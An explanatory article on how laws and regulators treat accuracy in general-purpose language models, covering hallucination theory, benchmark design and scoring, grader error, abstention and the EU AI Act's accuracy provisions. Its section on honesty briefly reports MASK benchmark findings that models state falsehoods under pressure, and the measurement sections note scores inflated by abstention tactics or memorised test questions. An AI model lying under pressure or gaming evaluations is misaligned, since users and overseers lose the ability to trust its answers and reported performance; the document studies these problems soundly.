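# How laws and regulators define accuracy obligations for general-purpose language models

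## What accuracy can mean for a language model

Accuracy obligations for general-purpose language models are legal duties that make companies responsible for the correctness of what these models produce. A general-purpose language model is trained on broad text and can do many tasks, such as answering questions and drafting letters, and developers can build it into many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. No major legal system simply requires these models to be accurate. The European Union's AI Act, data protection law, consumer protection law and defamation law can all apply to false output, but each attaches its duty to something different, and people use the word "accuracy" for most of these things. A company can therefore comply with one of these laws and break another with the same answer.

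### How a fluent answer comes to be false

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for each possible token given the text so far, selects one and adds it to the text. Developers first set these probabilities through pretraining, in which they fit the model to a very large body of text, and later adjust them so that the model follows instructions and gives helpful answers. The basic procedure does not look up facts. The model predicts plausible continuations, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains, and these can be wrong. Researchers use the term hallucination for a fluent statement that is false or that its source does not support. The US standards agency NIST prefers the term confabulation.

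In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

The same paper gives a mathematical account of such errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also classify them, by treating those above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, on a test set that is half valid sentences and half random errors. Where the training text contains a pattern, as with spelling, the classifier does well and the model seldom errs.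 For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which appear in the text many times.

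This result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training and web search reduce errors, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or outputting "I don't know". Model tests usually give no credit for abstaining. For the law, the important point is that facts about most private individuals resemble birthdays, because these people appear in a handful of texts if any, whereas facts about famous people resemble capitals.

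### Five meanings of the word

The most familiar meaning of accuracy is truth about the world, which researchers call factuality. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate in this sense whatever the user typed beforehand. An examiner needs a source of truth outside the model to check factuality, and sometimes there is none. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen reports that it asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century and got three different lists, none of which anyone could call wrong.

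Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user or the system supplies. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. Someone who wants a summary of a contract wants faithfulness, even to the contract's errors, while someone who asks when Google was founded wants the true date. Researchers disagree about which failure should be called hallucination, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition a test's designers choose affects what the test measures. For instance, when no supplied text supports or refutes an answer, *HalluLens* (2025) compares it with the training data, so an answer that was right at the time of training but is now out of date does not count as a hallucination. A company using that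 definition can report a low hallucination rate while its users read outdated facts.

Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed in a model's answers matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. She will often be wrong about individual days, but listeners know how far to rely on her. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each question. One version of the rule amounted to one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus three for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 75%. All four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on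 every question.

Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as he was born in autumn. When three answers to such a question differ, at least two must be false, but agreement proves little because a model can repeat the same mistake. Inconsistency also makes it harder for users to support a complaint, because the false statement they saw may not appear when an investigator asks the same question.

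Honesty about a system's aims depends more on the company's conduct than on any one sentence the system produces. Suppose a company presents its travel chatbot as impartial but has secretly instructed it to favour partner hotels. Every price and address the chatbot gives may be correct, but the user is still misled about the purpose of its answers. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that addresses this concern. According to the statement (FTC, 2026), companies that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers.

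Researchers use "honesty" in a related but narrower sense, to mean agreement between what a model outputs under pressure and what it outputs when the question is neutral. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. It scores accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing it with the answer the model gives when a prompt supplies a reason to state something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, but in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, GPT-5 likewise had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Across all the models in that evaluation,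 the two scores rose together slightly, so accuracy and honesty do not necessarily conflict, but a high factuality score does not establish that a model is honest.

### Model and system, provider and deployer

People who put questions to a language model are using an AI system, which is the product built around the model, with its interface, standing instructions, search tools and filters. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between the two. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many systems or applications. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model needs further components to become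 a system, and the Commission cites the Act's example of a user interface.

The distinction matters because the error rate depends on the whole product. Kalai and colleagues show this by adding a simple program to the four models they tested. The model answered each question twice, independently, and compared the answers. The program returned the first answer only if the two agreed, and otherwise abstained. With GPT-5, this reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 49% to 42% and the share answered wrongly, calculated from the paper's scores, from about 44% to about 14%, without any retraining. A law that sets duties for models would therefore apply to different figures than a law that sets duties for systems, even where the model is the same.

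The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose a bank licenses a language model and builds it into a customer chatbot that carries the bank's brand. The developer is the provider of the model. The bank is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider" under the Act) and, because it runs the chatbot, also the deployer. If the bank had instead taken a finished chatbot from a software firm and run it under that firm's name, it would be only a deployer. The customer who asks the chatbot about her own mortgage is neither. Other laws use different terms, but they all have the same practical problem, which is that one company may have trained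 the model, another written the instructions, and a third put the answer in front of the reader.

### What a law can regulate

A legislature that cares about false answers has to decide what to hold someone responsible for. It has four main options.

A law can regulate a model's error rate, meaning the share of its answers that are wrong on a stated set of questions, graded by a stated method. Engineers can estimate this rate before a product goes on sale, and a regulator can compare it with a threshold. But the rate doesn't show whom the errors affect. A chatbot that gives ten million answers a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong still makes 1,000 errors daily. Most will do no damage, but one may seriously harm someone.

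A law can instead apply to a single statement. The test is then whether that statement is true, and 9,999 correct answers to other questions are no defence if it is false. This standard suits people harmed by a false statement, but developers can do little in advance to ensure they comply, because nobody can check every sentence a model might produce.

Accuracy can also be judged against the seller's promises, by comparing what the seller claims about the product with what the evidence supports. A company meets this standard if it describes a mediocre chatbot truthfully, but not if it advertises an excellent one as infallible. ZwillGen argues that this is the workable benchmark because it does not require a regulator to decide what the best possible answer would have been. The outcome then depends heavily on what counts as a promise. According to a comment by the State Attorneys General (2026),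 the FTC's draft takes the view that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the "best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. The attorneys general agree that consumers rely on companies' public statements.

Finally, a law can regulate how much care a company took or what it was trying to make the system do. A careless company may still have innocent aims. Either inquiry examines the company's instructions, training choices and handling of complaints rather than the model's answers. A sincere effort can still leave a poor error rate, and the FTC's draft allows for this by excusing hallucinations as technological limitations. ZwillGen objects that no model has a natural state of accuracy for a company to depart from. Factual reliability itself results from deliberate steering, so anyone policing aims must distinguish steering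 towards accuracy from steering away from it. The objection has force against an inquiry into aims, but much less against an inquiry into care, which compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done.

### The case of Anna Berg

An invented case shows how much these options can differ. A company runs a chatbot with a low overall error rate and a standing on-screen warning that answers may contain mistakes. A user asks about Anna Berg, an accountant, and the chatbot answers that a court convicted her of fraud, though no prosecutor ever charged her. She notifies the company on day 10, but the chatbot repeats the claim on day 20.

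The answer is false about the world, but the facts do not settle whether it fails under the other four meanings. Whether it was unfaithful depends on whether the chatbot was working from a document. If it had retrieved a newspaper article that wrongly reported a conviction, the answer would have been faithful to the article but still false. Stating the claim flatly on so little evidence suggests poor calibration, though a single answer cannot prove it. The chatbot may have answered correctly on the days in between, which would make it inconsistent. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted to harm her or had any hidden aim.

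The company's position is just as mixed on the four objects of regulation. Its error rate is good, but its false statement about Berg is extremely damaging to an accountant. The warning helps the company if the question is what it promised, although a sentence elsewhere in its advertising could cancel that benefit. Its effort looks different before and after day 10, because it may have had no way to know about this error until then.

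The table shows roughly which of these objects each law addresses. The categories overlap somewhat, since a declared error rate, for example, is also a kind of promise.

| Body of law | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The rate of error, as a declared level of performance |
| Data protection law | A particular statement, when it is about an identifiable person |
| Consumer protection law | The promise about the product |
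| The FTC proposal of 2026 | The aim behind the answers |
| Defamation law | A particular damaging statement and, in many cases, the care behind it |

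## How the error rate of a language model is measured

Anyone declaring or checking a language model's error rate has to choose the questions, find the right answers, divide the model's long answers into claims, grade them, decide how to treat "I don't know", and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Each choice can change the error rate by several percentage points for the same model, and some can change it by far more.

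Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), by a Google team, cut it to 1,000 better-checked questions, and this version is widely used. Google also runs the FACTS suite, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes. It has four parts: 2,104 questions that a model answers from memory, 1,884 that it answers with a search engine, about 1,500 on images, and a "grounding" test in which it writes a long answer from a supplied document. The grounding test has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third benchmark,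 which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, and models answer them without tools.

### Choosing the questions

The reference class of an error rate is the set of questions used to compute it. Suppose a model gets 1% of common questions wrong and 30% of obscure ones. If 95% of the questions are common and the rest are obscure, its error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. If only half are common, it is 15.5%. A company that advertises the first figure and a critic who publishes the second could both be reporting honest tests of the same model.

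Benchmark designers choose hard questions because a test that every model passes cannot separate good models from better ones. For the memory test in FACTS, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that interest many users, picked the least frequent topics among them, and kept only the questions that none of five openly available models answered correctly. Haas and colleagues likewise removed questions that three leading models all got right. A score of 60% on either test is mainly a measure of how the model compares with others on difficult material, and the model's error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than 40%.

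A model's error rate also depends on the test's mix of subjects. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, or 2.7% of the total, apparently because of one contributor's habits. Knowing those dates would have raised a model's score by almost three percentage points.

A legal accuracy duty most naturally applies to the error rate on the questions people actually ask the product. The company running the product holds the record of those questions, so an outside examiner must get them from the company or guess what they are.

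### Finding the right answers

The answer keys used to grade language models contain mistakes. Haas and colleagues compared sources for the 1,218 questions left after they removed duplicates and balanced topics, and discarded 145 (about 12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. If such questions stay in a test, a model's correct answer can be marked wrong.

Haas and colleagues also had to decide how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The answer key gave 200, but a model calculated 180 from a rate of three stars a minute. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical answer, allowing no deviation for small counts, about 1% either way for medium quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's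 score by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions.

Cheng and colleagues had three people check every question and answer in their memory test, and required that Wikipedia support each answer. These checks make the answer key more dependable, but the Wikipedia requirement limits the test to facts that Wikipedia covers.

### Dividing long answers into claims

Each SimpleQA question asks for one short fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* acknowledges that, because of this restriction, the benchmark leaves open whether a model that does better on short answers also does better on long ones. Ordinary chatbot answers can contain dozens of factual claims, and an examiner has to separate the claims and check each one to grade them.

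The examiner then has to say whether the error rate counts claims or whole answers. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Anna Berg is an accountant whom a court convicted of fraud." If she is an accountant but was never convicted, one of the two claims is wrong, and the answer as a whole counts as wrong. The difference between the two error rates grows with the number of claims in an answer. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and an answer contains 20 independent claims, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. An error rate of 2% per claim is then an error rate of about 33% per answer.

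The FACTS suite uses the stricter unit. In its grounding test, one unsupported claim fails the whole response. In its image test, a response must include the essential facts on a list that people wrote in advance, and must not contradict the list or the image. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white and inside the mural, when it was black and underneath. Neither unit accounts for how serious an error is, so a misplaced signature counts the same as an invented criminal conviction.

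### Grading by people and by other models

People can grade a few hundred answers carefully, but benchmark designers usually use another language model to grade thousands of answers from dozens of models. They give the grading model the question, the reference answer or document, and the response, and it outputs a verdict.

These verdicts are often wrong when the responses are long. Cheng and colleagues used two judge models for their grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and compared both with human raters on 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the raters 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The published figures imply that the raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad responses. GPT-5 caught 46, but also rejected 69 good ones. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the raters 79% of the time, more often than either model,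 but would have caught none of the bad responses. Plain agreement is therefore a bad way to choose a judge, and Cheng and colleagues used a measure that gives good and bad responses equal weight.

Short answers are easier to grade, but a model may still grade them inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same responses ten times and found that the responses with the most varied grades typically added extra information, gave an approximate number, hedged, or stated that no such information existed. Models can also favour responses from their own model family when grading, which is one reason to use judges from two companies. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, after finding that a panel of models from three companies produced the same rankings.

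Rankings can survive a good deal of grader error, but a declared error rate may not. Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of real errors that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The reported error rate is then

*r* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the true error rate is 2%, and the grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct answers, the measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0474, or about 4.7%, more than double the true rate. Over 60% of the flagged answers are correct. False alarms outnumber caught errors because the model gives far more correct answers than wrong ones, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

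An examiner who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the true error rate from the reported one, using *e* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Estimating *s* and *f* requires people to grade a sample of the same kind of answers, and the estimates need to be precise. If the false-alarm rate in this example were 2% instead of 3%, the same reported 4.7% would imply a true error rate of 3.1%. If it were 4%, the true rate would be 0.9%. A company and a regulator that used these two false-alarm rates could therefore calculate error rates that differ by a factor of three from the same verdicts.

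### Counting abstentions

A model that declines to answer has not stated anything false, but it has not helped either. The usual measures differ in how they count such responses. The table applies four of these measures to two 2025 models, using the results that Haas and colleagues report for SimpleQA Verified. The last two rows follow from their figures.

| Measure | How to compute it | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
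|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | Right answers ÷ all questions | 50.9% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | Right answers ÷ questions the model answered | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 89% | 20% |

GPT-5 looks far better on the first row, the two models are level on the second, and Claude Opus 4 looks far better on the others. The results differ because Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and GPT-5 only 5.4%. If a law requires "accuracy" without naming a measure, a company can choose the one that favors its model.

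The hallucination rate is especially easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues define it as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or declined to answer. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines the other 60 has a rate of 25%, although it has given twice as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were false.

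How often a model abstains depends heavily on its instructions. Artificial Analysis tells models to answer only if they are confident. The research organisation Epoch AI has instead encouraged guessing since August 2026, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, by adding a message to each question that begins, "This is a guessing game, not a test." Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A deployer's own instructions can presumably change a product's abstention rate just as much, so a test under one set of instructions may describe the product badly under another.

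Abstention also gives developers a way to improve a score without improving the model. Artificial Analysis's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100 and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. At one point in 2026, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It can only have achieved this by abstaining on nearly every question it would have got wrong. The grounding test in FACTS guards against this tactic by having judges fail any response too vague to help, such as telling a user who asks why revenue fell that the company "faced challenges".

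### Calibration error

Abstention is an all-or-nothing signal, while calibration concerns degrees of confidence. To measure it, an examiner asks the model for a percentage confidence with each answer and groups the answers by that percentage. In each group, the examiner takes the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error:

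calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |share right in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points. A model can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. If it gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right, its calibration error is zero. Calibration is useful to readers only if the product shows them the percentages.

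### Allowing for chance

Even with a perfect key and a perfect grader, a test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions comes out right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error is plus or minus 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with a true accuracy of about 88% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. In the FACTS grounding test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5 69.6% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, each with a margin of 2.1 points. These differences are too small to rank the three models.

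The formula doesn't work when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. An examiner can instead calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. If the rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately 3/*n*. An examiner who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, and with 3,000 answers the limit falls to about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that a chatbot makes fewer than one error in 10,000 answers, an examiner would need about 30,000 answers, all correct and correctly graded.

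These margins account only for chance in which questions were selected. They are valid only if the examiner picked questions at random from the reference class, and they don't account for grader error. Repeating the test doesn't help with either problem. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found almost no change in the scores. This shows that the procedure is stable, but not that the answer key or the grader is right.

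### Current scores and how far they disagree

Models have improved quickly on these tests. The best model in the 2025 study by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% by December of that year. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 94% on its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page. Epoch AI instructs models to guess, which may explain some of the rise, but an instruction cannot supply facts that a model lacks, so most of the rise must come from better recall.

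No model in the original FACTS evaluation reached 70% overall. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leader on the search test and GPT-5.2 as the leader on grounding. The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, revised in October 2026.

| Test | Measure | Leading model in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy over all questions | Not named | 94% |
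| FACTS search | Accuracy over all questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 85.6% |
| FACTS grounding | Responses with every claim supported | GPT-5.2 (March) | 76.2% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Right minus wrong, from −100 to 100 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Accuracy over all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

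A different model thus comes first on each of the three measures, even though the questions are the same. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right but only about 5% wrong, because it abstains much more often. Which model is more accurate depends on whether a missing answer or a false one does more harm, and that differs between a pub quiz and a question about somebody's criminal record.

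Rankings differ even more between benchmarks. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first of 36 models on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and eleventh of 15 on FACTS a month later. This is partly because it declined 30% of the questions in the FACTS memory test, where an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer. On that test, GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth by accuracy on all questions but seventh by accuracy on the questions it attempted. The tests also measure different skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on grounding but 20 points lower on search.

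A model's score can also change because the benchmark does. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The firm warns that the drop reflects the new question set rather than worse models. A provider that declared its score in September could find in October that the published score no longer matched, even though its model had not changed.

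### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Benchmarks often measure less than their names suggest. Jackson and colleagues present AA-Omniscience as a test of "knowledge calibration", but they record only whether a model answers or declines, and never ask how confident it is. It is a good test of whether models abstain at the right moments, but it cannot yield a calibration error. The overall FACTS score, which Cheng and colleagues call a holistic measure of factuality, is a plain average of four dissimilar tests. OpenAI's o3 ranked fifth on that average, although only 36% of its responses passed the grounding test. Its overall rank would therefore have been a poor reason for a law firm to choose it for summarising contracts.

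A model may also have seen the questions before, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. If a model has memorised the answers, its score does not measure its reliability on other questions. Designers guard against this by keeping some questions private, as in FACTS and AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience, the average scores differed by 0.2 points, so memorisation does not seem to have distorted the results much.

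It is hard to establish that a benchmark score predicts performance at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability. This suggests that a high rank on a general index is weak evidence of fitness for a particular job. It doesn't show that factuality scores are wrong, because the tasks demand much more than correct facts.

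*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) tried to turn the AI Act's requirements into tests for language models. It found that legislators deliberately write in general terms to leave judges some discretion, so engineers cannot tell which measures count. It also found that the available tests were thorough for general capability but often "simplistic and brittle" for matters such as privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still described "persistent gaps in measurement" across responsible AI. Official bodies have begun to draft their own test methods.

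### What can be measured well, and what cannot

Measurement works best on closed questions, which have one short, stable answer that anyone can look up. Examiners can build a large answer key, graders seldom have to interpret anything, and the sampling formulas apply. Summaries of a given document are the next best case, because a person who has read the document can say whether it supports a claim. This check is still difficult to automate, as the weak automated judges in the FACTS grounding test show, but a company can pay people to do it on a sample.

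Contested questions have no agreed answer to grade against, so benchmark designers leave them out. Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources disagreed about it, and dropped the question if nobody could repair it. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer. An examiner could still check whether a model reports a dispute fairly, but this takes judgement, and two careful graders may disagree.

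The tests leave out claims about private people for other reasons. The FACTS memory test, for example, would exclude a question about whether a court convicted Anna Berg, both because Wikipedia has no article about her and because the test excludes yes-or-no questions. A high score on that test is therefore no evidence of accuracy about people like her, and the account by Kalai and colleagues of facts that appear only once in the training text gives reason to expect worse results. In principle, an examiner could ask a model about thousands of private individuals and check every alleged conviction against court records. But if such accusations are rare, showing how rare would take tens of thousands of checked answers under the 3/*n* rule, and many of the records are not open to the public. The test would also generate damaging claims about real people.

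Most companies don't need an error rate for everything a model might be asked. Guldimann and colleagues note that language models are hard to evaluate because nobody can foresee all their uses, but a product with a narrow job largely avoids that problem. A bank with a mortgage chatbot, for example, can draw 1,000 real questions from its records, have its mortgage staff write the right answers from the bank's own terms, and grade the chatbot's responses by hand. If 20 are wrong, the error rate is 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, which the bank could declare and a regulator could check. Jackson and colleagues also recommend choosing models by task, after finding that the leading models in their six subject areas came from three different laboratories.

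This reply is correct but limited, and it makes a numerical duty workable for many products built on general-purpose models. The bank has to repeat the test when it changes the model or its instructions, or when customers start asking different kinds of questions. It also has to keep the product to its task, because the 2% figure doesn't apply if a customer asks the mortgage chatbot about, for example, her accountant, Anna Berg. The bank can instruct the system to decline such questions and then measure how often it does.

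## The EU AI Act: accuracy as a declared level of performance

The EU's AI Act will require companies to declare how accurate their AI systems are, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Even for those, the Act sets no minimum score, and the company chooses how to measure accuracy. A bank that knows its mortgage chatbot is wrong 2% of the time does not have to disclose that figure, because the chatbot is not classed as high-risk.

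### What Article 15 requires

The first three paragraphs of Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover accuracy. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The duty applies to the system's level of accuracy, so a single wrong answer does not breach it.

"Consistently" here refers to the level of performance. A system could still comply if it answers the same question differently on different days, as long as its error rate stays steady. It might not comply if an update raises its error rate from 2% to 6%.

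Paragraph 2 gives the European Commission the task of encouraging "benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement) institutes, but does not oblige it to publish a test or a pass mark. Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, an introductory passage that explains the Act without adding duties, links this task to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which sets the largest error a shop scale may show at a given load. The AI Act has no equivalent limit. One would be hard to write because, while an error of ten grams means much the same in every shop, the harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used.

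Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. A metric is a measure, such as the share of job applications from which a system extracts the right qualifications. The level is the system's score on that metric. Paragraph 3 is the only one of the three paragraphs that produces a figure for others to check.

### Intended purpose in place of a number

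The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it does not define accuracy. Under recital 74, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on that purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material.

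Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose language model. The tool extracts qualifications from job applications and ranks the applicants. Its purpose determines several of the choices an examiner has to make. The reference class is applications in the languages and for the kinds of job for which the firm sells the tool. Accuracy in the extraction step means faithfulness to the application, since the employer wants to know what each applicant wrote. The purpose also determines which errors are serious. Missing a degree is serious because the applicant may lose an interview as a result, which probably wouldn't happen over a misspelt street name.

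Sales material helps define the tool's intended purpose, so the firm cannot easily narrow that purpose afterwards. If its brochure promises that the tool handles applications in any EU language, the firm would struggle to defend an accuracy test that used only applications in English.

The tool's accuracy is also judged against the state of the art. If rival tools misread 1% of qualifications and this one misreads 10%, the firm will find it hard to call its level appropriate. The standard rises as models improve. But the comparison works only if the rivals measure the same thing in the same way, and Article 15 does not require this. The firm can therefore use the intended purpose to decide which errors to count, but not how many are acceptable.

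### Where the provider has to show its work

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to include the level of accuracy, with its metrics, against which the provider tested the system, the level that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected level. The tested and expected levels can differ. For example, a hiring tool that scores 97% on typed applications may do worse on photographs of handwritten ones, and the instructions should include this. "When appropriate", they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people, which for a hiring tool might include applicants who write in a second language.

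Providers give these instructions to deployers, not to the people a system assesses. Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act must also enter their instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. Applicants, journalists and competitors should then be able to read the declared figures.

The provider must also keep a technical file for the authorities. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include the metrics, dated and signed test reports, and the overall accuracy that the provider expects for the intended purpose. In the file, the provider must explain why the metrics suit the specific system. This requirement is the Act's main safeguard against a provider choosing whichever metric makes its product look best. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 show that a company could easily do this.

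The Act's risk management rules do require thresholds, but the provider sets them. Article 9 requires the provider to continuously identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The hiring firm might decide, for example, that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 1% of qualified applicants. A regulator can ask how the firm arrived at 1%, but the Act gives no alternative figure.

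### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk in this second way if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product's safety.

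Most AI systems fall into neither group. The European Commission reports an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The bank's mortgage chatbot is not high-risk if it only explains loan terms to customers, but if the bank used the same model to evaluate customers' creditworthiness, that system would be high-risk.

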